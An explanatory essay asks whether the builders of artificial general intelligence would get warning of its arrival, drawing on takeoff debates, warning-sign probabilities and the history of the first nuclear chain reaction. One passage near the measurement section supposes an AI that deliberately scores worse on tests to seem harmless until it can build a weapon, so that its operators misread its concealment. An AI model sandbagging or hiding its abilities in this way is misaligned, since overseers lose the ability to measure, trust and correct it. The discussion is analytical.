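# Would the builders of artificial general intelligence see it coming?

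## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people. Several large AI companies are trying to build one, and researchers disagree about how much warning those companies would have. Some argue that staff on a serious project would see clear signs of progress well before it succeeded. Others argue that the decisive abilities could appear in a system without anyone having planned, predicted or understood them, so the staff would find out hardly any earlier than everyone else. The disagreement matters because some safety commitments take effect only once somebody notices that AGI is close. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even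 chance of success in the next two years."

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Definitions have multiplied since. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires that AGI equal or surpass human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A machine could meet OpenAI's definition but not the report's if it did most paid work better than people but was very bad at many mental tasks that nobody pays for. The broad sense of the term is enough for most of what follows, but deciding whether AGI has arrived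 requires a more precise definition.

A deliberate push is a funded, organised project whose stated aim is AGI, even if that aim is not precisely defined. OpenAI runs one by its own account. Its charter says it will attempt to build AGI directly, and Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, repeated the mission in March 2026 as chair of the foundation's board. The company's newer principles put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026), but TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* lists an automated AI researcher and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth among the company's goals. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term, records that the leading labs have all informally named AGI as their goal, with surprisingly little agreement on what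 it means.

### What the builders can see

The builders are the people inside such a project who see its unpublished results. They see a good deal weeks or months before the public does. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety research and refinement before releasing GPT-4. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that could reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney) reported that the public would wait months for it. Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in internal use from 24 February 2026, according to the third-party notes *Claude Mythos Preview*, and published its description of the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

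Outsiders cannot easily close this gap. Bengio and colleagues report as a general matter that the leading companies hold internal systems more capable than the public ones, and according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) even regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do. The gap may widen. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected companies or governments increasingly to keep systems with advanced coding or research skills to themselves. (On the narrower question of models able to speed up AI research, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected the companies to keep them inside, and a fifth expected public release.)

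In the same interviews, the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading labs. The lab researchers may have information that the academics lack, but people who expect explosive growth also have more reason to join those labs. The sample of 25 volunteers, out of 182 people invited, is too small and too self-selected to separate the two explanations.

A builder can also have access to a system without knowing what it is capable of. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) openly speculates that companies may assess their internal systems less systematically than the ones they release, and so learn of some problems only after something fails.

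The public's position is worse in two ways. Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that the timing of a big development depends on the peak knowledge in a field and hardly at all on the average, so that people outside the leading project learn little about timing from their own sense of how hard the problem is. His better-known claim, the one in the title, is mostly about something else. Katja Grace (2021) reads it as a claim about common knowledge: no development will ever make it socially acceptable, for everyone at once, to act as if AGI were a pressing problem. Builders could hold strong private evidence in a world with no fire alarm at all. (Yudkowsky did also expect the evidence itself to stay arguable until very near the end, and that part does concern the builders.)

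### Progress, distance and arrival

"Would they see it coming?" combines three questions that can have different answers. Can the builders tell that they are making progress toward artificial general intelligence? Can they tell how far they still have to go? And could they tell that they had built it?

Progress is the easiest to detect, at least on a chosen scale. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the abilities of a well-educated adult as its standard, divides them into ten domains drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. That is progress on this scale, but it does not mean OpenAI was 57% of the way to AGI, because nobody knows whether the remaining 43 points will take more or less time than the first 57.

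Builders can know they are making progress without knowing how much work remains. A reader commenting under Yudkowsky's essay illustrated this with a twenty-sided die that is rolled until a 1 comes up. The expected number of remaining rolls is 20 at the start, and it is still 20 after any number of failures. Suppose AGI similarly requires an unknown number of insights, and each new one has a 1 in 20 chance of being the last one needed. The builders would know they were gaining real insights, but they would still expect to need 20 more immediately before they succeeded.

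The same visible progress would reduce the number of insights the builders expect to still need if they knew something beforehand about the size of the whole task. Suppose they know that it takes at most 20 insights, with every number from 1 to 20 equally likely. At the start they expect to need 10.5, and after ten insights without success they expect to need 5.5 more. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone has such knowledge about AGI, because they would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to get, and that knowledge tends to come when the problem is solved.

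The die is an extreme case. Builders usually know more than a die-roller does, because they know something about what is missing. For example, the scoring scheme that gave GPT-5 its 57% also found a serious deficit in long-term memory. Still, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2026 that it is unclear how to measure how far AI systems are from matching human cognitive abilities. OpenAI's two-year trigger depends on somebody being able to judge that distance.

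The arrival of AGI has also been hard to define, including in contracts. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed. According to a December 2024 press report, the companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they agreed instead that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and OpenAI's announcement also tied the end of revenue sharing to the panel's verdict. In April 2026 the companies made the payments independent of technological progress, and Willison took the clause to be dead. The episode is limited evidence about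 whether engineers would recognize AGI, because a contract needs a test that would hold up in court, while an engineer could be privately convinced by less. But it does show that full access to the system would not by itself have settled whether AGI had arrived.

Conversely, builders who have no idea in March how far away artificial general intelligence is might clearly recognize it when it arrives in April.

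### How developers train a language model

Most of the current evidence comes from large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model is a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developers feed it text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. According to Bengio and colleagues, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months.

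Training loss is the average error of these predictions. The error on one word is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word, so the loss is about 1.39 if that probability was one quarter and about 0.69 if it was one half. Training lowers this average. In a second stage, post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers, such as correct solutions to mathematical problems.

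A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that developers use to score and compare models. Developers need benchmarks because the loss, which they can watch hour by hour, is an average over all kinds of text and does not show how well a model handles a particular subject, such as chemistry or contract law. But each benchmark tests only what somebody thought to ask, and Bengio and colleagues add that good scores do not reliably carry over to real use.

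### Unplanned, unpredicted, unexplained

People often call the surprising abilities of such models "emergent". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) identifies two uses of the word in the research literature. Some writers mean a sudden, unforeseen jump in accuracy as models grow, a claim that other researchers contest. Others mean any ability that nobody explicitly trained the model to have. These properties are different, and people often confuse them with a third. An ability is unplanned if nobody aimed at it, unpredicted if nobody forecast it, and unexplained if nobody knows how the system does it.

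A pocket calculator's arithmetic is none of these. A language model's skill at predicting text is planned and unsurprising, since developers can forecast it fairly well with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate the training loss to computation, data or model size. But the skill is unexplained, because researchers often cannot trace how the finished network gets from a given input to its output.

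An ability can also be planned without being predicted. DeepMind built its program AlphaGo to play the board game Go, but another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay recalled a forecast, made only a few years earlier, that a machine would need ten years or more to play so well. The forecaster may not have worked at DeepMind, though. Only the builders' own expectations matter for what builders can know, and outsiders' surprise is poor evidence of those expectations.

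Claude Mythos Preview's skill at computer security is an example of an unplanned ability that somebody might well have foreseen. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" over the company's previous best model on many benchmarks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. But attackers exploit bugs, and a developer who teaches a model to write and repair code has some reason to expect that it will get better at finding them.

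The usual example of an ability with all three properties is three-digit addition in early large language models. Nobody set out to teach those models addition, the scaling laws for loss did not predict when they would learn it, and a network's weights come with no explanation of how it does it. Builders are most likely to miss this kind of ability, because they have neither a plan that would lead them to test for it nor a prediction of roughly when to look. They discover it only if somebody happens to try it.

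A deliberate project can produce unplanned abilities as easily as any other project. Developers choose the data, the size of the network and the training objective, but the objective is a stand-in for what they want. As Bengio and colleagues point out, predicting the next word only partly coincides with giving people accurate, useful answers. Developers discover afterwards what else the network learned during training. A company could therefore spend a decade and a fortune trying to build AGI and get the decisive ability as a by-product.

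### What makes a sign useful

A sign is an observation that is more likely if AGI is near than if it is not. Its value depends first on its hit rate (how often it appears when AGI is near) and its false-alarm rate (how often it appears when AGI is not).

Suppose a builder starts with a 5% probability that AGI is within two years, then sees a sign that appears in 80% of cases where AGI is that close. How much the sign should raise the probability depends on how often it also appears when AGI is further away. Imagine 1,000 projects in the same position. In 50 of them AGI is within two years, and 40 of those 50 show the sign. If 40% of the other 950 also show it, that adds 380 projects, so AGI is within two years in 40 of the 420 that show the sign, or about 9.5%. If only 4% of the others show it, that adds 38, and the probability is 40 out of 78, or about 51%.

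| Sign appears if AGI is near | Sign appears if it is not | Probability after seeing the sign | Probability after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 40% | 11.6% | 0% |
| 80% | 4% | 51% | 1.1% |

In the middle row, a sign that always appears before AGI but also appears in 40% of the other cases leaves the builder with a probability of AGI below 12%. A list of everything that would surely happen before AGI is therefore not enough, because the builder also needs to know how often each sign appears without AGI. That second piece of information is more useful for raising the alarm, though the list is more useful for ruling AGI out, as the zero shows. Even the good sign in the last row misleads nearly half of the builders who see it.

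Weak signs can add up. Each sign of the 80%-and-40% kind doubles the odds, so five of them, if independent, would raise the builder's estimate from 5% to about 63%. But benchmark scores tend to rise together, because the same larger models and better training improve them all, so five rising scores may provide little more evidence than one.

Lead time, the interval between the sign and the event, also matters. Someone who needs two years to prepare cannot use a sign that appears the day before, however reliable it is, and signs that appear early enough to help will often produce more false alarms.

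The rates in this example are invented, and nobody can yet replace them with measured ones. Yudkowsky remarked that if we had watched a thousand Earths go through the same events, we could look up how reliably a computer's victory at Go precedes AGI by ten years. We have no such record, so anyone who assigns a hit rate to a sign of AGI has to base it on the history of other technologies or on lesser abilities in existing systems.

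## The arguments for and against visible signs

The argument that builders would see AGI coming needs four premises:

1. AGI takes intent and resources, so nobody will build it by accident.
2. Weaker versions will come before the full one.
3. The builders can measure their progress.
4. The measurements tell them how far they still have to go.

Someone can accept some of these premises and reject others. Yudkowsky, the best-known opponent of the conclusion, accepts the first and a version of the second. The first premise implies only that artificial general intelligence will have builders. Even the first three together imply only that those builders would know they were making progress, not that they would know when they would reach it.

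### Intent and resources

In a podcast interview, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made fun of films in which a lone inventor suddenly invents an extraordinary machine (Roberts and Brooks, 2018). He compared the plot to a man telling his wife, "Martha, I accidently built a 747 in the backyard." Brooks said that inventions of that size need a whole structure to change around them.

Brooks also guessed, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, that AGI would take "a hundred years, or more, of concerted effort", and then allowed that it might take several hundred. One of his comparisons was gravitational waves, which Einstein predicted in 1916 and physicists first observed in 2015, 48 years after Rainer Weiss sketched the method that worked.

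Brooks looks right about resources, since nobody could pre-train a leading language model without noticing the cost, but less so about the distance. Brooks (2017) wrote that no existing program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Language models now write and repair software. That progress took an enormous deliberate effort, which fits the premise, but it happened in less than nine years, so the programs of 2017 were a poor guide to the distance.

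The physicist David Deutsch has a more principled reason to rule out building AGI by accident. In "Creative Blocks", an essay published in abridged form by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argued that AGI must be possible because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, including a brain. But somebody has to know what the program should do before anyone can write it. Deutsch thinks people differ from apes and all existing programs because they create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. (Deutsch (2019) uses the word "thinking" only for processes that can do this.) Nobody knows how people do it, so nobody can yet specify the program.

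If Deutsch is right, the builders will get one clear sign, because they will have to understand thinking before they can program it. That sign may come only shortly before the program itself. Deutsch points out that humans have this ability and apes do not, so the information needed to produce it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concludes that "just a single idea" may be missing. The builders could therefore make no progress for decades, then have the idea and need only enough time to write the program.

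The obvious objection comes from learning systems, and it is older than the field's name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed that researchers build something like a child's mind and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Developers now train language models in much the same way, on a vast scale.

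Deutsch had considered this route and thought it hopeless. He compared the idea of a machine that turns experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas to treating infections by balancing the bodily humours. But natural selection produced the human brain without understanding anything, and Deutsch's own point about DNA suggests that the last step was small. So understanding does not strictly have to come first. (Natural selection did have hundreds of millions of years, so this is no proof that the blind route is quick.)

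A modest version of the first premise holds. AGI will almost certainly come from people who are trying to build it, and those who doubt there will be visible signs agree. Replying to an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky said that it is "rather easier to build an AGI on purpose than by accident" (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). But the decisive ability may still come as a by-product of a training run, when nobody is expecting it.

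### Networks that wake up

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described a far more extreme accident. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) lists several ways superhuman intelligence might arise, including that large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up. In that case there would be no project or builders, so nobody would be in a position to see the signs.

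Two facts give the idea some support. A brain is a network of cells, none of which is intelligent by itself. General intelligence has also arisen without a designer at least once. In the exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that natural selection favoured machinery for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and that the same machinery turned out to be general enough for building nuclear plants.

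Neither fact shows that connecting enough parts is sufficient. Natural selection repeatedly favored brains that worked better, and training repeatedly adjusts a neural network's weights to reduce its errors. No comparable process acts on the internet as a whole. Engineers alter its parts to carry traffic faster and more cheaply, but no process strengthens the connections that happen to make the internet more intelligent.

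Knowing how an animal's neurons are wired has not been enough to reproduce even a worm. Brooks noted that biologists had known the full wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, 302 neurons and 7,000 connections, for about thirty years, but a project to simulate the animal was by its own account less than half finished.

An AGI that arises with no optimising process behind it is therefore possible but has no known precedent. (A network of already trained language models would be different, because its intelligence would have come from the training.) In the same paper, Vinge also suggested, more credibly, that the decisive event might surprise even the researchers involved, who would have been adjusting the parameters of a series of models that had all been inert. In that case, people would be running and watching a training process but would still get no warning.

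### Weaker versions first

Paul Christiano (2018) gives the standard reply to that scenario in *Takeoff speeds*, arguing that "before we have incredibly powerful AI, we will have AI which is merely very ..." ("Takeoff" is the usual word for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.) He reasons that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to work out than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to make it, somebody will make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still be very valuable, so its makers would have a strong reason to use it.

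Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one takes 100%. If Christiano is right, the whole world will live through a period of unprecedented growth before the most extreme growth begins, and the builders will see it coming even earlier because they have the systems first.

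Christiano also reasons that if a company can raise a given sum from investors to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have profited six months earlier by raising half as much for an AI that would merely transform it. Brooks made a looser version of this point in the podcast. He said that really nasty AI systems would come before an evil superintelligence, grumpy ones before those, and disdainful ones earlier still, and that people would change course along the way.

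### One missing component

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how the weaker versions might not appear. He imagined a project that lacks only one key insight. Its system performs poorly for years because the missing piece holds back all the others. When the programmers find it, the system jumps from below human level to far above it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes the same possibility as a single insight that turns pattern matchers into true intelligence without gradual progress.

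A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms explained why AGI might never be merely human-level. Suppose AGI needs three abilities, and developers reach human level on them one at a time. While they work on the third, they keep improving the first two, so by the time the third reaches human level, the first is far beyond it. Current systems have similarly uneven abilities. GPT-5, for example, has weak long-term memory.

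But an uneven profile can also help the builders. If they know that memory is missing, they can watch for progress on it. Bostrom's scenario surprises them only if they do not know what the last component is, or do not know that it is the last.

Bostrom also gave a version that needs no sudden insight. Suppose a system has two parts, one full of specialised tricks and one that reasons in a general way, and it always uses whichever answer is better. Say, with invented numbers, that the specialised part always scores 50, while the general part starts at 5 and gains 5 points a month. The whole system's score stays at 50 for nine months and then climbs by 5 points a month, which looks like an abrupt takeoff to anyone tracking only that score. Tests of the general part alone would show steady progress from the first month, enough to work out when it will pass 50. So a jump in performance can come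 with plenty of warning, provided that somebody thinks to test the general part separately.

Christiano replied that he did not think missing components of this sort were common in the history of technology, and he thought that past applications of AI had depended relatively little on key insights. He also argued that if general ability is enormously useful, designers will want it as early as possible and will accept a slow or expensive system to get it. General ability would then first appear in a weak form, well before anyone could make it powerful.

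The history of deep learning, as Brooks told it in Roberts and Brooks, gives each side some support. Its central technique, backpropagation, caused great excitement in the 1980s, but almost everyone in the field gave up on it after it ran into its limits. Three fairly small changes revived it: more computing power, a better mathematical function inside each artificial neuron, and a way of preparing a deep network a few layers at a time. When people asked Brooks how he could have failed to see this coming, he answered that there had been perhaps a hundred similar ideas and nobody could tell this one from the others.

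Brooks says this even though he is sure that AGI will not arrive suddenly. The decisive pieces had existed for twenty years, and he could not pick them out despite forty years in the field. However, deep learning took about ten years to go from working much better to dominating machine learning. Outsiders such as Brooks missed the start, but anyone training these networks could see them improve over that decade.

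### Chimpanzees and chain reactions

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample to gradual progress is the human species. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of what he calls the brain technology of humans, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten adds that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step made little difference, while the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

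Christiano answered that natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. When a process improves one thing, other things can change abruptly as a side effect, and a few simple changes to a chimpanzee may have been enough to make it vastly better at tasks that had hardly mattered to its ancestors. AI companies, by contrast, want their systems to be useful and will soon make any easy improvements. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee case to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to have a sales department, then sells millions overnight once it opens one, whereas a company that cared about profit would have opened one sooner.

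Yudkowsky accepted that the circumstances differ but not that this invalidates the example. He argued that, whatever natural selection was favouring, a small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain produced an ability that covers an immense range of subjects. Such designs therefore exist, and AI developers could come across one.

Both points seem right, and together they leave the length of the warning open. Developers who want general ability are more likely to find weak forms of it early, but nobody knows whether the easiest design to find is a weak one. Astral Codex Ten tries to estimate the length by comparison with evolution. The seven million years between chimpanzee-like ancestors and humans are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4% of the history of AI up to the time of the debate is roughly one year. The post calls the comparison forced. Even if it held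 exactly, builders with a chimpanzee-level system would not know that they had a year before a human-level one.

The two also argued about AI that improves AI. Christiano expected systems that are mediocre at this to come before systems that are great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an example from nuclear physics, in which a small change separates a chain reaction that dies out from one that runs away. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. With a factor of 0.999, a million neutrons fall to about 45 after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, about 0.2% higher, they grow to about 22 billion.

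Even in this example, though, the builders would have some warning. When a steady source feeds neutrons into a pile whose factor, *k*, is below 1, each source neutron leads to *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on. The total, including the original neutron, is 1/(1 − *k*), which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Anyone with a neutron counter would therefore see the count rise steeply before the reaction could sustain itself, although an outsider waiting for useful power would see nothing. Physicists have a theory that puts the threshold at exactly 1, but nobody has such a theory for machines that improve machines.

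Astral Codex Ten doubts that the nuclear comparison fits. Nothing in AI research corresponds to neutrons dying out, so any system that can reliably improve itself, however slowly, is in some sense past the threshold. The post instead describes research as joint work by people and machines, in which each discovery takes fewer hours of human labour than the last. The human share will become very small before it reaches zero, and the builders could hardly miss this because the

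 work being taken over would be their own.

Yudkowsky could avoid that conclusion only by holding either that no AI can do two thirds of the work of serious AI research without being able to do all of it, or that systems will pass through the intermediate levels in hours or days. Astral Codex Ten finds both unlikely, and says that in some laboratories interns probably do a lot of the work but still need the brilliant professor for some problems.

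By this stage the dispute is mostly about how long before a powerful system a weaker one appears. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that there is always some precursor. He said that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed for about an hour before the first critical one. He expected an AI that is mediocre at improving itself to precede a great one by a month, or possibly an hour, whereas Christiano's picture of the economy implies years. A weaker version that appears an hour earlier satisfies the second premise but is of no practical use.

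Yudkowsky and Christiano could not settle the length by analogy, because history offers both smooth and abrupt cases. They looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed and found one in competition mathematics. Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano put it below 4%. OpenAI had a model of gold-medal standard by August 2025. That counts somewhat in Yudkowsky's favour, but it is weak evidence about whether AGI would arrive suddenly, because Christiano had not based his low figure on the claim that progress is smooth. He said at the time that he could not easily use a trend line to predict the result so far ahead.

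### Whether the builders can measure progress

Suppose the weaker versions do appear, and with years to spare. The builders still need a measure that shows them getting closer.

The builders have one very smooth measure, perplexity, which is the training loss in another form. It is the number of equally likely words among which the model is in effect choosing, so a loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4. In the debate that Astral Codex Ten collected, Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on a standard perplexity test, with no jump. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that perplexity does not show what a model can do. He argued that nobody can tell from the numbers why a model at one point on the line is useful and a model slightly further back is a toy, and he thought that OpenAI's staff could not have said in 2015 at what size the interesting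 behaviour would begin.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI whose intelligence triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15 on some scale, and it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Its intelligence tripled in both years, and people who had the scale and knew what 200 meant would have seen the transformation coming. Yudkowsky objects that researchers identify the right scale only afterwards. He said the smooth lines would predict the jumps very well for somebody who had already watched this happen on a few other planets.

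Christiano called this bogus. He was willing to predict steady progress in the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does and its scores on existing benchmarks, and if Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong measures, he could propose better ones. The challenge is fair, because a critic who calls every smooth measure irrelevant without naming a relevant one makes his position impossible to test. But it does not help the builders much, since they may have a dozen smoothly rising measures and no idea which of them matters.

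Deutsch would say that no advance in AI is a sign of progress toward AGI. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of one of his talks, states that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." Brooks made a similar point when he suggested that researchers may be building ladders while people say they are getting closer to the moon. Researchers could measure a ladder's growth accurately, but it still would not get anyone to the moon.

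According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch says nobody can test for AGI the way they test a piece of software, because human thinking consists mainly in choosing one's own motivations. If he is right, the builders could not measure their progress with any benchmark.

The difficulty mostly goes away under the economic definition in OpenAI's charter. A machine could meet that definition without creating an explanation in Deutsch's sense, and a company can measure how much paid work its systems do. So the third premise is fairly secure if AGI is defined by its output, but very doubtful if it is defined by how it thinks.

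Another objection, which applies under any definition, is that a system might do worse on tests than it could. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that wants to destroy humanity, has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and expects to need an IQ of 800 to build the weapon it has in mind. Its best strategy is to seem harmless for a year. The builders' measurements would then stop rising during the year when they mattered most.

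One reply is that a system would make clumsy attempts at concealment before competent ones, and the clumsy ones would alert the operators. Yudkowsky also expected clumsy attempts, but he thought the operators would misread them. They would see the system avoiding behaviour they disliked and be pleased with how well it had turned out.

### "I don't see how to do it"

In his 2017 essay on fire alarms, Yudkowsky argues mainly against the last premise, that the builders can tell how far they have to go. The essay's better-known claim, about common knowledge, is separate.

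He illustrated the claim about common knowledge with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They asked groups of three students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. People look around, see calm faces and stay calm. A fire alarm works because it makes leaving the building socially safe.

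Builders also work in groups, so good private evidence may not be enough. Thirty engineers could each notice something alarming in the same week, see no one else react, and say nothing. A commitment such as OpenAI's promise to stop competing takes effect only when the organisation reaches a judgement, so this silence could block it even if every engineer had good evidence.

He also argued that when experts say a technology is fifty years away, they are usually reporting a state of mind: "Well, I don't see how to do the thing." They are in that state whether the technology is fifty years away or two. He noted that Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi both dismissed as remote or impossible things that they themselves would achieve within three years.

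If builders would nearly always fail to see how to build AGI, whether it was two years away or much further off, then their failure to see how should not change anyone's estimate of when it will arrive. Someone who gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving within two years should still give it 5% after hearing that the leading engineers don't know how to build it.

Yudkowsky similarly argued that the difficulty of engineers' own work does not show that AGI is far away, though engineers often say it does. A company does not pay leading engineers to do what a student can do in a week, so their work will be hard every year, including the last one before AGI, even as their tools improve. He had asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a single graduate student to match, in one week, anything the whole field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five.

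He also described a conference panel on which well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two panellists answered. One suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that a reader can resolve only through common sense. At the time, machines scored 50 to 60% on them, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90%. Within months a new method had reached about 70%. The prediction still held, but the panel's hesitation is more significant, because the same people had been confident about what would not happen for decades.

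Yudkowsky stated some of the argument's limits. He wrote that by three months before the first chain reaction, Fermi no longer thought it was impossible or decades off, because he was "looped in on everything and saw how to do it." Yudkowsky also said that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible beyond one or two years. That leaves open the possibility of predictions within the two-year period in OpenAI's charter. His harshest remarks are about people who lack access to the leading project. On his account, people with access do get a warning, though a shorter one.

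The argument shows that researchers' failure to see how to build AGI is almost no evidence of how far away it is, but believing they see how could still be strong evidence that it is close. How strong depends on how often researchers have believed this and been wrong. In Brooks's history of the field, for example, researchers enthusiastically took up neural networks and then dropped them three times before the revival that lasted. A team that believes it knows every step to AGI may know only the first few.

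### The die and the tank

The twenty-sided die example from the comments on Yudkowsky's essay shows mathematically why it could be hard to tell how far away AGI is. If each new insight is a roll with a 1 in 20 chance of success, the chance of needing more than *n* further rolls is 0.95 to the power *n*, however many have already failed, so the expected wait never gets shorter.

OpenAI's trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Fourteen rolls give a 51% chance of at least one success, and thirteen give 49%. A project that makes fourteen rolls every two years therefore meets the condition from the day it opens, while one that makes thirteen never meets it, even just before it succeeds. What the researchers discover along the way makes no difference to whether either project meets it.

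Even if a project's results don't show how close it is to artificial general intelligence, the pace of research could be a useful sign, because the builders can still see how quickly they are producing insights. If a project goes from five insights a year to ten, its chance of success within two years rises from 40% to 64%. More researchers, more computing power or the automation of research could all increase the pace in this way.

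The commenter's model assumes that everyone knows the number of sides. If nobody does, the builders' forecasts can become less accurate as success approaches. Suppose the die is equally likely to have 10 sides or 100. At the start, the builders expect to need 55 rolls, the average of 10 and 100. After twenty failures, the probability that the die has 10 sides falls to 13%, and they expect to need 88 more rolls, even though the next one might succeed. Experts can therefore reason correctly and still become more pessimistic shortly before a breakthrough.

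Filling a tank is the opposite case. If the gauge on a 1,000-litre tank shows 800 litres and water flows in at 50 litres an hour, the tank will be full in four hours. To calculate this, you have to know the capacity, measure the level in the same units and be able to rely on the flow. Research is like this when a theory fixes the target in advance, as it does for a chain reaction, or when the builders have settled every detail of a design and only have to build it. It is more like rolling a die when the next step depends on an idea that nobody has had, or on picking the right one out of Brooks's hundred.

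Training ever larger language models falls somewhere between the two. Developers can measure progress, since the loss goes down in a regular way as they add computation and data, but nobody knows what loss, if any, corresponds to AGI.

A project that depends on chance insights can also turn into one of steady work once it has the last insight it needs. The builders' lead time is then however long that work takes. For gravitational waves, it took 48 years from Weiss's sketch to the first observation. For a language model, it might take the weeks or months of a new pre-training run, or it could take a few days if the last insight were a change in post-training or a better way of using an existing model. The builders would get even that much warning only if they recognised the insight as the last one. Otherwise they would count it as one more attempt and expect to need another twenty.

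## What earlier engineering projects knew in advance

On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. The reactor was a "pile" of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium set into them, and the team had known for days almost exactly how many layers of brick it would need. Less than four years earlier, Fermi had thought the idea would probably fail. The team left a good record of its beliefs and measurements in between, which shows when it went from guessing to knowing.

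### From one chance in ten to a forecast in bricks

The physicist Leo Szilard believed in nuclear chain reactions more than anyone, and had been thinking about them since 1933. Szilard (1968), in *Reminiscences*, recalled that he gave up in December 1938 because he could not make the process work, and wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent. He did this within days of the discovery, by chemists in Berlin, that a neutron can split a uranium atom. When Szilard heard the news in January, he saw at once that the fragments ought to release more neutrons, which could split more atoms.

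Szilard asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to warn Fermi that the possibility of a chain reaction should stay secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" When they asked him why, he said the possibility was remote, by which he meant 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

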